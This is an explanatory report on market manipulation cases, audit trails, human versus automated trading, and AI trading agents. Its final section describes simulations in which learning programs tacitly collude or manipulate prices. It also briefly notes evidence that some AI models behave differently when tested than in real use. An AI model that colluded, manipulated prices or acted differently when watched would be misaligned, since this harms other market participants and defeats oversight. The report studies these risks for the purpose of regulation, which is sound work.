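The E-mini fell 3.61 percent while the program was running between 12:17 and 2:40. The CFTC argued that Sarao's orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between offers and bids, and that this imbalance helped cause the crash. It supported this with sworn statements from one of its investigators and from Terence Hendershott, a finance professor at Berkeley, as Lofchie reports in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. Two hours of false offers could have discouraged buyers, leaving fewer of them when Waddell & Reed began its much larger sale at 2:32.

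But Sarao switched the program off about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. According to the CFTC, the price typically rebounded when he did this. On 6 May it instead fell almost 5 percent in about five minutes. He also used the program on at least 442 trading days, and the market did not collapse on the others. The study of the complete order book mentioned earlier found it highly unlikely that his spoofing caused the crash, though this does not rule out that it contributed.

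The CFTC said that at 2:40 Sarao's 3,600 contracts, worth about $200 million, nearly equalled all the bids in the book. By SEC and CFTC staff's count, the book had held $2.65 billion of bids ten minutes earlier, about 13 times as much. The gap is partly because bids were disappearing quickly, and probably also because the CFTC counted only those at the ten visible prices.

Sarao later admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC (2016). The consent order that ended the civil case also finds that he contributed to the imbalance. He accepted these findings in a settlement, so the evidence about the crash never went to trial. He may well have made an unstable market slightly worse, but the crash would probably have happened without him.

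### Why the charges took five years

The exchange, CME, had noticed Sarao before the crash. In March 2010 he told CME officials by e-mail that he was showing a friend what high-frequency traders did almost around the clock, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015). On 6 May, the day of the crash, CME sent him a message saying that traders must enter orders in good faith, intending to trade.

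SEC and CFTC staff published their main report on the 6 May 2010 crash in September of that year. The CFTC didn't file its complaint against Sarao until 17 April 2015, and it kept the case sealed until his arrest four days later. The complaint doesn't explain the delay, but it suggests some reasons. One is that the specific ban on spoofing in futures took effect only in July 2011, so the CFTC had to allege manipulation for the day of the crash. That meant arguing that Sarao was able to move the price, that he intended to, and that he made it artificial.

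Investigators who start from completed trades can also overlook a spoofer. Waddell & Reed's sale stood out because all 75,000 contracts changed hands, whereas Sarao's largest orders resulted in no trades. To build a case against Sarao, investigators needed the cancelled orders, evidence of a pattern over many days, and his e-mails.

By then he had made about $40 million from trading E-minis, though not all of that necessarily came from spoofing. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's settlement required him to pay more than $38 million and banned him from trading for life, according to Lofchie's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*.

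Later review linked anonymous orders to one person, recovered a sum close to his profits and removed him from the market. It could not prevent the first losses of the traders who sold to him at artificially low prices, and it took so long that it didn't prevent many later ones either. Earlier charges might have deterred him from continuing.

### Connecting records from different firms

Sarao traded one contract on one exchange, so CME's records covered his E-mini orders. But orders for a US stock can pass through several brokers and go to more than a dozen exchanges. FINRA and the exchanges each saw part of this activity, and after the Flash Crash the SEC wanted one database that covered all of it. It proposed this database, the consolidated audit trail, in 2010, required the exchanges and FINRA to plan it in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016.

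The records are useful only if their times agree. If a trader sells shares on exchange B and cancels a large bid on exchange A 10 milliseconds later, the sequence might suggest spoofing. But if A's clock is 20 milliseconds slow, the records show the cancellation first, and the suspicious sequence disappears. US and EU rules therefore require firms and exchanges to keep their clocks close to a standard time.

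Each firm also gives an order its own identifier. When the pension fund's broker splits a sale into 2,500 child orders and sends one to an exchange, the database links the broker's identifiers to the exchange's in a chain and gives the whole chain a single identifier. The final, corrected version reaches regulators in time to investigate a crash but not to stop one. It arrives at 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day after the trade, according to the SEC's March order, *Joint Industry Plan* (2026).

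The audit trail covers stocks and options but not futures, so it would not include orders like Sarao's. Investigators would still have to combine the audit trail with CME's records to follow a crash that spreads from the E-mini to stocks.

EU transaction reports have separate fields for the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision and for its execution. If a portfolio manager decides to sell and an algorithm carries out the sale, one field contains a code for the manager and the other a code for the algorithm. For a market maker's automatic purchase, both fields may identify an algorithm. These codes give investigators a starting point, but they still have to find out who wrote the algorithm, who approved it and why it acted as it did.

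### The cost of keeping everything

The US audit trail handled about 610 billion events per trading day in 2024. Cloud computing for it cost $135 million that year, or about 88 cents per million events, down from $1.25 in 2022. The SEC had expected the whole system to cost $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was $249 million. Cuts reduced that to $188 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* (2026).

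These costs led to a dispute over who should pay, and then to changes in what the database keeps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | A federal appeals court strikes down a funding arrangement that let exchanges pass all the costs to brokers. |
| September 2025 | The SEC lets the operators stop most provisional linking of orders and delete data more than five years old. |
| January 2026 | The SEC ends the reporting of customers' names, addresses and dates of birth. |
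| March 2026 | The SEC approves further savings, including a spending cap and the deletion of data more than three years old. |
| November 2026 | The SEC proposes to take control of the database from the exchanges and FINRA. |

InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* describes the court's decision and the five-year limit, and RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports its reduction to three years.

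The shorter limit could matter in a slow case. The CFTC charged Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash, so under a three-year rule, a database could have deleted that day's orders almost two years before the charges, unless investigators had already copied them. Investigators could still ask exchanges and brokers for records, but the SEC created the audit trail partly to avoid assembling evidence that way. Removing customers' names seems less harmful because investigators can ask a broker for the name behind a suspicious account. It also protects millions of innocent investors if someone steals the data.

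FINRA (2026) told the SEC that the audit trail plays an essential role in overseeing markets. FINRA uses the data and its affiliate runs the system, so it has an interest in keeping the audit trail. In its review, the SEC also asked whether the database was necessary, but in November it proposed to keep it and collect substantially the same information (SEC, 2026). Congress would pay for the system, and the public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Congressional funding would end the argument between exchanges and brokers over costs, but it would make the system depend on money that Congress could cut.

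### From records to alerts

Surveillance software searches the records for suspicious patterns and sends alerts to analysts. The CFTC's complaint against Sarao describes a pattern such software might look for. On 3 March 2014, he bid for 2,000 contracts and within a fifth of a second offered 169 for sale one price step higher. After selling 20, he cancelled the bid. A few seconds later he placed another bid for 2,000, sold the remaining 149 contracts and cancelled again. A program could flag any large order that a trader cancels within a second of trading in the opposite direction.

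Some honest traders would also trigger a spoofing alert. A market maker might bid for 2,000 contracts, sell a few, then cancel the bid because of bad news. Suppose the software examines a million sequences of orders a day, of which 100 are spoofing. If it detects 90 percent of the spoofing and wrongly flags one in a thousand honest sequences, it produces 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Raising the threshold for size or speed would reduce the false alerts, but a spoofer could learn to stay just below it.

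An analyst then has to find out whether the pattern recurs, whether the trader profits from it and whether there is an innocent explanation. There seem to be no reliable public figures for the share of alerts that people investigate closely. A firm's software may filter out many alerts before anyone sees them, as Citigroup's did in May 2022.

### Two Sigma's altered models

Software that looks for misleading orders is unlikely to help when a faulty model produces normal orders. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma settled SEC charges for $90 million after a researcher changed its live trading models without adequate oversight. The CFA Institute blog post *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) says that this went on for nearly four years and that the SEC blamed weak internal controls.

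A model might be meant to buy 10,000 shares when it receives a certain signal. If someone secretly doubles the weight it gives that signal, it might buy 20,000. The order can still pass every limit, and the audit trail would accurately record the purchase. EU-style fields would identify the right algorithm but not show that anyone had altered it.

A firm can detect unapproved changes to a trading model by comparing its current settings with the approved ones, and it can help prevent them by not letting anyone change the settings alone. It needs a record of each change as well as each trade. Losses may not reveal an unapproved change, because every strategy has bad months, and people have even less reason to investigate a change that happens to increase profits.

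### Jane Street in India

In July 2025 SEBI, India's securities regulator, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. SEBI alleged that the firm had bought large quantities of the index's shares and futures to support the index, while using options to make much larger bets that it would fall. Jane Street is contesting the case, and SEBI's staff reportedly disagreed about the trades.

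Such a scheme can be profitable even if the share purchases lose money. Suppose a firm buys $100 million of bank shares, pushing the index up 1 percent, and later sells them at a loss of $1 million. If the firm has meanwhile used options to bet against $1 billion of the same shares, a 1 percent fall in the index could earn it up to about $10 million.

SEBI's allegations concern 21 options expiry days, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026). Between January 2023 and March 2025, Jane Street made 443.58 billion rupees from index options and lost 76.87 billion on shares and futures. SEBI called 48.43 billion rupees, about $567 million, unlawful gains.

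Unlike Sarao's false offers, these orders resulted in trades. Buying shares while betting against the index doesn't prove manipulation, because an arbitrageur may do the same when the two prices have drifted apart. Investigators have to judge whether the size and timing of the share purchases made sense without the options.

Jane Street denies manipulating the market and says that two reviews in late 2024, by the National Stock Exchange and by SEBI's surveillance department, found no evidence that its trades had moved the index to benefit its options. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, the reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months that SEBI later examined. They therefore don't clear the firm for the whole period, but they show that people with access to detailed trading records can reach different conclusions.

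SEBI barred Jane Street from the market before hearing its defence, then lifted the ban that same month after the firm deposited the disputed money. SEBI acted much faster than the authorities did in the case against Sarao, but it imposed a serious penalty before anyone had tested the evidence.

Jane Street then asked India's Securities Appellate Tribunal to make SEBI hand over more documents, including order records that identify the other traders. In September 2025 the tribunal ordered SEBI to explain its refusal and paused the regulator's hearings with the firm. SEBI says it has provided the material it relied on, and has called the amount of data Jane Street wants "absurd". In October 2026 the tribunal reserved its order on the documents, and has not yet ruled on whether the trades were manipulative.

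## Trades that people still decide

In some parts of the market, a person still considers each trade before it happens. This is true on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, which closed on 23 March 2020 after two people at the exchange tested positive for COVID-19. Electronic trading continued, so researchers could compare the exchange with and without its floor traders. People also negotiate trades in large blocks of shares, corporate bonds and unusual derivatives, although programs have taken over much of the smaller trading in bonds.

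### What the floor traders did

About 500 people worked on the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor before it closed, according to Markets Media. Computers already handled about 80 percent of the exchange's volume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). The people on the floor mattered most in the opening and closing auctions. Many funds need to trade at the closing price because they use it to value their holdings or track an index.

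In these auctions, each stock's designated market maker handles any gap between buy and sell orders. Suppose that just before 4 p.m. investors want to buy 500,000 shares at $40 but sell only 400,000. The market maker can sell the missing 100,000 shares, or raise the price until some buyers drop out and more sellers appear. Selling too cheaply costs the market maker money, and raising the price too far gives the buyers a bad deal.

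Floor brokers, who act for clients such as investment funds, could add, change or cancel discretionary orders (D-Orders) until ten seconds before the close. Other traders had to submit ordinary closing orders by 3:50 and generally couldn't change them afterwards. The exchange also left D-Orders out of its published estimates of the closing price until 3:55. A fund that feared others would react to its selling could therefore hide its order for longer, and cancel it if the price moved against it. D-Orders made up about a third of closing volume.

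When the floor closed, D-Orders disappeared, and the market makers took part electronically from elsewhere.

### Were prices worse without them?

*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) compares New York Stock Exchange stocks with similar Nasdaq stocks before and after the exchange's trading floor closed. The pandemic disrupted trading in both groups, so anyone looking only at the New York stocks would have mistaken the effects of the virus for effects of the closure. For example, if spreads widened from 5 cents to 10 on the Nasdaq stocks and from 5 cents to 11 on the New York stocks, the researchers would attribute only the extra cent to the closure.

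Spreads and pricing errors both grew on the New York stocks relative to the Nasdaq ones. Pricing errors, which are roughly temporary gaps between a stock's price and its underlying value, rose by 2 to 6 percent, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). Spreads rose by 11 percent, according to Money (2023). In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, the effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions.

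The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if the floor had stayed open. This is a strong assumption for March 2020, because Nasdaq lists more technology companies and the pandemic hurt some industries far more than others. Matching similar stocks reduces this problem, and the gradual reopening provided another test. About a quarter of the floor brokers returned on 26 May, and some market makers returned on 17 June. Ringgenberg and colleagues concluded from these two partial reopenings that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

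Even if the floor did improve prices, part of the benefit may have come from D-Orders, a useful type of order, rather than from human judgement. Clients could use D-Orders only through a floor broker, so they lost them when the floor closed. The exchange could in principle have let clients send similar orders from their own computers.

Hu and Murphy (2020) found in *Vestigial Tails?* that the closing auction worked better in some ways while the trading floor was closed. By 3:55, the exchange had usually matched orders for 56 percent of the auction's final volume, but during the closure it had matched 84 percent. The error in its estimate of the closing price fell by about 31 percent relative to Nasdaq. Both improvements disappeared when the floor reopened.

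Some of this improvement was almost automatic, because with D-Orders gone, most orders had to arrive by 3:50, which made an estimate at 3:55 more complete. That helps other investors plan their trades, but it doesn't show that the final price was better. Hu and Murphy's evidence on final prices comes mainly from 2011 to 2018. If a stock last traded at $40.00 and closed at $40.12, about two thirds of the 12-cent jump would typically reverse by the next morning on the New York exchange, compared with one third on Nasdaq. Larger reversals suggest that temporary shortages of buyers or sellers distorted the closing price.

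On days when index futures, index options and stock options all expire, many more investors trade at the close. Hu and Murphy found that the exchange's published price estimates became about 41 percent less accurate on those days, while Nasdaq's barely changed. This counts against the exchange's claim that its mix of people and computers works better in volatile markets.

If investors valued the floor highly, some might have traded elsewhere while it was shut. Monthly volumes in *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020), from SIFMA, the trade association for US brokers and banks, give some support to this idea.

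| Month in 2020 | New York Stock Exchange's share of US volume (%) | Off-exchange share (%) | New York Stock Exchange's share of on-exchange volume (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 13.0 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| February | 13.0 | 37.7 | 20.9 |
| March | 12.3 | 36.6 | 19.4 |
| April | 10.8 | 41.6 | 18.5 |
| May | 10.4 | 41.9 | 17.9 |
| June | 11.0 | 41.9 | 18.9 |

The exchange lost market share to other exchanges as well as to off-exchange trading, and recovered slightly in June. But the decline had begun before the closure, and most of its customers stayed. They also had little choice at the end of the trading day, because the exchange runs the only closing auction in the stocks it lists. Market share also changes for many other reasons. The three largest exchange groups handled about 60 percent of US share volume in February 2020 and 45.1 percent in February 2026, long after the floor had reopened,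 according to SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026).

The trading floor probably gave investors a modest benefit during the day. The evidence on its effect at the close is conflicting, and the brokers' special privileges make it hard to tell how much their judgement contributed.

### Selling a block of shares

Away from the floor, people still negotiate some large share sales directly. Suppose a fund wants to sell 2 million shares of a company whose stock trades at $40, with about 4 million shares changing hands on a normal day. An algorithm that limits itself to 10 percent of daily volume would take five days. If the price typically moves 2 percent a day, the proceeds could easily be $2 million above or below the shares' current value of $80 million, even before the fund's own selling pushes the price down.

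A bank might instead offer to buy all the shares that evening at $39.20. The fund gives up $1.6 million but knows what it will receive. The bank's trader has to judge why the fund is selling, who might want the shares, and how far the price will fall when others find out. The bank can call possible buyers before making its offer, but everyone it calls learns that a large sale may be coming.

Negotiation is slow and may fail, so it has to offer much more liquidity than electronic trading does. Polimenis (2006), in *Trading on the Floor after Sweeping the Book*, modeled a trading floor that competes with instant electronic execution. A deeper market can absorb a larger order for the same change in price, and in his model the floor has to be at least twice as deep as the electronic market to make up for its slower and riskier trades.

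### Asking five dealers for a bond price

A company usually has one main class of shares but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own maturity date and interest rate. Many of these bonds rarely trade. An investor often asks several dealers for quotes instead of placing an order in an order book.

Suppose a fund's trader wants to sell bonds with a face value of $5 million. The bonds last traded four days ago, at 98.50 percent of face value. Interest rates have risen since then, so the trader expects about 98.30. She picks five dealers on an electronic platform and sends them the bond's identifier, the amount, and the fact that she is selling. They have a few minutes to answer.

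Four dealers bid 98.28, 98.25, 98.20 and 98.05, and a fifth declines. The trader can accept the best bid and receive $4.914 million, or reject them all. A hundredth of a percentage point is worth $500 on this trade, so the gap between the best and worst bids is $11,500.

The trader could have asked ten dealers, and one of them might have bid 98.32. But the nine losers would have known that someone was selling $5 million of the bond. The winner has to resell it, and if the losers lower their own bids by 0.10, that could cost the winner $5,000. A dealer who expects this will bid less. The trader has to choose between more competition and more secrecy, and for a large trade she may prefer to call one dealer she trusts.

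### Electronic doesn't mean automatic

The trader in this example traded electronically, but she chose the dealers and accepted the price herself. Her firm could automate those decisions by setting rules in advance, such as asking five dealers for bids and accepting the best one if at least three reply and the bid is within 0.10 of an estimated value. Dealers can likewise let a program calculate and send their bids.

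The DESK's *Nearly half of US credit e-traded in June* (2026) gives the latest figures for how much of the whole market trades electronically. The automation figures come from the trading platform MarketAxess (2025) and apply only to trades on that platform.

| What someone measured | Electronic (%) | Automated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume in bonds of safer companies (investment grade), June 2026 | 53 | No figure |
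| Volume in bonds of riskier companies (high yield), June 2026 | 34 | No figure |
| Trades by MarketAxess's largest clients, third quarter of 2025 | All | About 67 |
| Dealers' responses to requests in US investment-grade bonds on MarketAxess, 2025 | All | 88 |

MarketAxess also says that dealers' algorithms won up to 87 percent of trades in US investment-grade bonds. If that held for its largest clients too, programs would have acted on both sides of at least 54 percent of their trades. But these are shares of the number of trades, and programs handle mainly small trades. The company sells automation tools, so it has an interest in showing that clients use them.

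Trades of $5 million or more account for only about 2 percent of investment-grade trades but about 45 percent of the volume. MarketAxess says dealers and investors still do most of these large trades by telephone or chat. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026), about 35 percent of them now go through electronic requests or portfolio trades, up from 7 percent just under a decade ago.

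Electronic trading has grown unevenly. Its share of investment-grade bond volume hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, according to The DESK's *E-trading flat as US credit volumes balloon*. Its share in municipal bonds, which US states and local governments issue, was only about 21 percent in early 2026, according to The Bond Buyer's *Muni market continues to adopt electronic trading* (2026).

### Hundreds of bonds at one price

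In portfolio trading, an investor sends dealers a list of bonds, often hundreds of them, and each dealer bids one price for the whole list. If a person took three minutes to value each of 300 bonds, the job would take 15 hours, so dealers rely on programs for most of the valuation.

When a dealer makes a single bid for many bonds, a mistake in valuing any one of them also matters less. Suppose the dealer's estimate for each bond is typically wrong by 0.5 percent, and the errors are unrelated. Across 100 bonds of equal value, the typical error in the total is a tenth as large, or 0.05 percent. Errors that affect every bond, such as misjudging interest rates, don't cancel out, but the dealer can hedge much of that risk.

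Portfolio trades made up 13.8 percent of US corporate bond volume in June 2026. The share was 18 percent on 30 September 2025, when bond trading reached a record $84.7 billion, according to Coalition Greenwich, a research firm. MarketAxess's average daily portfolio trading rose 47 percent in the year to May 2026, to $2.1 billion (MarketAxess, 2026).

A dealer's trader may still approve the bid for a $150 million list of bonds, but she no longer decides the price of each bond. She approves one total and perhaps looks at a few bonds that were hard for the program to price.

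### Derivatives with terms of their own

Some derivatives have no standard version to quote. Suppose a company borrows up to $200 million at a variable interest rate to build a power station. It wants to exchange its variable payments for fixed ones, but the amount it owes will depend on how fast construction goes. It also wants the right to cancel the exchange if the project loses its permit.

A bank can use a program to estimate interest rates, but people still have to negotiate what counts as a company losing its permit, who bears the cost of a delay, and how much collateral the company must provide. Lawyers then write these terms into a contract. A wording mistake could matter more than a small pricing error.

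There seem to be no reliable public figures for how often programs complete deals like this alone, but the share is probably close to zero. By contrast, in US futures, which are standard contracts, non-electronic trading was already below 4 percent of volume by 2018.

Options exchanges fall in between, because traders can combine standard options into complicated packages. Cboe still runs a trading floor for these packages. Its chief executive, Ed Tilly, said in 2020 that electronic trading would close the floor once brokers there no longer provided a service to customers, according to *Will US exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*.

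### Judgement, cost and habit

A shortage of recent, comparable prices is one reason for keeping people in bond trading, but it is no longer enough on its own to require a person. Just over 11,000 different US corporate bonds trade on an average day, according to Coalition Greenwich. There are about 128,000 trades a day, or roughly a dozen for each of those bonds, and other bonds don't trade at all. A good trader can estimate a price from similar bonds, news about the company and knowledge of who needs to sell, but dealers' programs now make such estimates for most requests.

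Large trades leave more room for judgement, and a person's time costs little relative to their size. Suppose a trader can always get a price 0.05 percent better than a program can, and her extra work costs $60 per trade. She gains $5,000 on a $10 million trade but only $50 on a $100,000 trade, so the firm will automate the smaller trade even though she gets a better price on both.

One of MarketAxess's clients, an investment manager, seems to have followed this logic. It set out to automate trades of $2 million or more, and in two years the share of them it automated rose from 54 to 82 percent by number and from 14 to 35 percent by volume. People still handled less than a fifth of the trades, but those made up almost two thirds of the volume.

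Keeping a large sale secret takes judgement about which dealers to approach. A program can make some of that choice, for example by dropping dealers when past requests to them led to bad price moves. On the New York Stock Exchange, much of the floor brokers' advantage in secrecy came from rules that kept their orders out of the public estimates until 3:55. The exchange also had a financial reason to keep those rules. Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Orders brought it $52 million to $101 million in fees in 2018.

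Trust gives people a more lasting advantage. Battalio, Ellul and Jennings (2005), in *Reputation Effects in Trading on the New York Stock Exchange*, describe a theory that repeated face-to-face dealing protects traders from others who know more. If a broker sells 50,000 shares without mentioning that another 2 million are coming, the buyer will remember and can avoid that broker next time. In an anonymous order book, the buyer doesn't know who the seller was. But dealers on a bond platform often know the client's name, so a reputation doesn't always depend on meeting in person.

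Unusual terms are probably the best reason to keep people involved in trading, because someone has to decide what the contract should say before a program can price it. This reason weakens when many customers ask for the same terms and the industry turns them into a standard product.

Human review is not necessarily useful just because there is time for it. The manager in the first section has all day to sell her 500,000 shares, and a program still places the orders. An older study of the American Stock Exchange, described in Finextra's *Study backs floor brokers over electronic exchanges*, credited floor brokers with skill in timing, sizing and pricing orders. Execution algorithms now make those choices.

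### Could people take over again in a crisis?

During the crash of 6 May 2010, firms that went back to trading by hand could cover only some of the securities their programs had handled. They had too few traders, so more practice wouldn't have solved this. If a program quotes prices in 500 stocks and a trader can manage ten, the firm needs 50 traders, and it won't employ that many for an emergency that lasts one afternoon every few years. The New York Stock Exchange had about 2,000 floor brokers a few decades ago and only a few hundred by 2020.

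When the floor closed, computers took over from people at a few days' notice, in one of the most volatile months on record, and the stock market kept working at a somewhat higher cost. There is no comparable evidence that people could replace the computers.

People could more plausibly take over in corporate bonds, because they still make the largest trades by telephone every day. MarketAxess says its platform does exceptionally well when markets are volatile, which suggests that clients don't simply go back to the telephone. But this is the company's description of its own business, and it doesn't show that those clients got good prices.

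No study seems to measure whether traders lose their manual skill after years of automation. The reopening of the New York floor offers a little indirect evidence. On the first day back, with about a quarter of the usual brokers, D-Orders made up 19.1 percent of the closing auction, compared with 32.9 percent in January. Three days later, in one of the exchange's largest closing auctions ever, floor brokers executed more than 780 million shares, according to NYSE (2020). The brokers could still do their jobs after two months away, but that is a short break, and trading volume doesn't show how well they traded.

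A bigger risk may be that new traders never learn the skill. The average number of traders on US corporate bond desks has recently risen, according to The DESK's *US credit traders watch volumes, e-trading grow*, so experienced people still get regular practice with difficult trades, but their junior colleagues have fewer small trades to learn from. In *Leading the Last Human-Only Trading Desk*, Burkhardt expects AI agents to take over more junior work, such as researching how a client's trades went, and argues that firms will have to rethink career paths. He is head of AI at Broadridge, which supplies technology to trading firms, and he offers no measurements.

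Stock market makers could have staff practice by trading a few stocks by hand, but staff would learn little on a quiet day about trading in a fast market. In a crisis, they would be more useful in a reopening auction, where they would have several minutes to choose one price for each stock instead of having to update thousands of quotes a second.

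## Learning algorithms and language-model agents in markets

Most of the programs described so far follow rules that people wrote. Someone had set Waddell & Reed's algorithm to sell 9 percent of recent volume, and investigators could later see what was wrong with that rule. A learning program works out its own rule from the results of its trades. A language-model agent, which uses the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads news and prices and reasons in words about what to buy or sell. Even the people who build these systems may not know beforehand how the systems will trade in a particular market.

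### What firms have deployed

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. Her source was *AI in Trading* (FMSB, 2026), a review for which the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, talked to its own members. Because she relied on the review, it isn't independent evidence for her statement, but it gives more detail.

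In trading, AI most often supplies one input to a larger system. A VWAP algorithm might use a learned model to forecast the day's volume, then split the parent order by ordinary rules. Some firms also let AI choose the venue. FMSB knows of no language models that trade directly. In its example of a currency dealer, a language model is too slow to be used directly in trading, so it turns news and central bank documents into a signal for other models.

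ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) covers 836 uses of AI reported by firms. Ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, together 1.6 percent of the total. Agentic systems made up 17 percent of all uses, mostly for internal work. The count doesn't show how much money each use controls, and one trading program may matter more than many drafting tools.

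The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of UK financial firms in October 2026. Among the 105 that answered in full, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). About two firms, or 2 percent, had given agents broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The results also cover more than trading, so an agent that acts within restrictions may be handling complaints.

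The fund manager Aberdeen Investments has built agents that search its data and policies for the trading team, according to The DESK's *ICMA 2026* (2026). Since 2023 it has also let some orders be executed without a person handling them, mainly low-value orders and those for its passive funds.

Some small investors have gone further. The US retail broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Breeden was talking about trading firms, so these accounts don't contradict her. The number of accounts doesn't show how much money the agents control or how often they trade.

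### Programs that learn to hold back

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied what happens when several learning programs trade in the same market. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* summarises two of their working papers from 2025. The three researchers simulated a market with speculators who receive news about an asset's value, noise traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, long-term investors who ignore the news, and a market maker. The speculators were learning programs that had no way to communicate and no instructions to cooperate.

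The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates how much every possible action is worth in every state of the market. After each trade it updates one entry, in the standard version like this:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next state)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ makes later profits count for slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95 and the old estimate for a large purchase is $100. If the purchase makes $30 and leads to a state worth $60, the new estimate is $98.70. Because the formula includes the value of the next state, a program can learn to avoid a trade that is profitable now but reduces later profits. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries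 another at random, less often over time.

Speculators can make more money by buying less. Suppose two of them learn that a $40 share is worth $41.20. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents, and both pay the final price.

| What the speculators do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $40.80 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $40.60 | $1,800 |
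| Only one holds back | 3,000 and 4,500 | $40.75 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

Both do better if they both hold back, but either can then make an extra $225 by buying 4,500 shares. Regulators have therefore generally assumed that people need to communicate to keep such an arrangement going.

In the simulations, the programs earned more than competing speculators would when there was either little noise trading or a lot, but not in between. With little noise, they learned a price trigger, meaning each program learned that the others would trade aggressively after it pushed the price past a threshold. A program can't see the others' orders, but a price of $40.75 instead of $40.60 reveals a large purchase. If both speculators in the example go back to buying 4,000 shares for two rounds, the one who deviated forgoes $400 for a gain of $225. More noise makes this threat less effective, because random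 price moves hide the speculators' trades.

When there was a lot of noise, the programs held back because they had learned badly. Suppose a program tries several large purchases, and random price moves make them unprofitable. Its estimate of their profit drops, so it stops making large purchases. Since it also experiments less over time, it may never correct that estimate, even though they are profitable on average. This error probably affects large orders more than small ones, because the same unlucky price move loses more money on a larger order. Goldstein calls the trigger strategy "artificial intelligence" and this mistaken caution "artificial stupidity".

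In both cases the market became less liquid and prices less accurate. In the example, competing speculators move the price two thirds of the way to the share's true value, while speculators who hold back move it only halfway. The two cases would need different tests. A firm could find the learning error on its own by checking whether its program passes up profitable trades. It would probably see a price trigger only by testing the program against others that had learned to respond to it.

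In the second working paper, programs with some ability to plan ahead learned to manipulate prices. When the asset's value rose, they bought together until the price overshot, then gradually sold to momentum traders, who buy because a price has been rising. The result depends on having such traders to sell to. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reports that in a related study by Dou and others, learning programs sometimes failed to coordinate, which made prices more stable.

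### Would real trading programs collude?

Goldstein expects the simulations to be a good guide to real markets because a program, unlike a person in an experiment, can't tell a laboratory from a real market. That is true of a program that uses a table of estimates, but perhaps not of a language model, because Breeden mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

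The simulated market itself also differs from a real one. A real firm loses money on every bad trade its program makes while learning, so it has good reason to limit experiments. It also competes with people, programs with fixed rules and newcomers who would take the profits that others leave. If a third informed trader in the example also bought 3,000 shares, the profits of the two who were holding back would halve to $900 each.

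FMSB describes reinforcement learning that adjusts order timing and the prices a dealer quotes to clients, within ordinary limits. It also gives a purely illustrative example of two bond dealers whose learning agents set spreads and order sizes with little human input. FMSB argues that the risk of collusion between such agents is in principle the same as between two human traders.

The Nasdaq dealers of the 1990s give this argument some support. They rarely quoted odd eighths of a dollar, which suggests that people too may settle into a profitable pattern that is hard to trace to an agreement. But investigators can question people and read their messages, while there may be no agreement to find if programs reach the same result by trial and error.

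So far, the evidence for learned collusion among traders comes from simulations. Researchers can't easily look for it in market data because, as Goldstein notes, the available records don't show which traders use which algorithms.

### When many agents read the same headline

Language-model agents raise more concern about herding, where many traders buy or sell together. Laboratory results are partly reassuring. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), agents paid more attention than people to an asset's underlying value and did not produce the large price bubbles that human traders do. But they varied less than people, which is a weakness if they all make the same mistake.

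Wang and Saxena cite a prediction-market study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. By the usual formula for averaging equally correlated forecasts, that implies a correlation of about 0.68 between their errors. Wang and Saxena also cite a study in which language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and the more capable models acted more alike.

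The Bank for International Settlements launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study what makes language-model agents' decisions more or less alike. The agents manage portfolios in a simulated market alongside rule-based programs. The project was still under way in November, and no results seem to be out.

Wang and Saxena ran a simulation in which they gave three language models a position in a stock and then showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything. The models did the same after reading the fake press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. That release also fooled people, so this weakness is not unique to language models.

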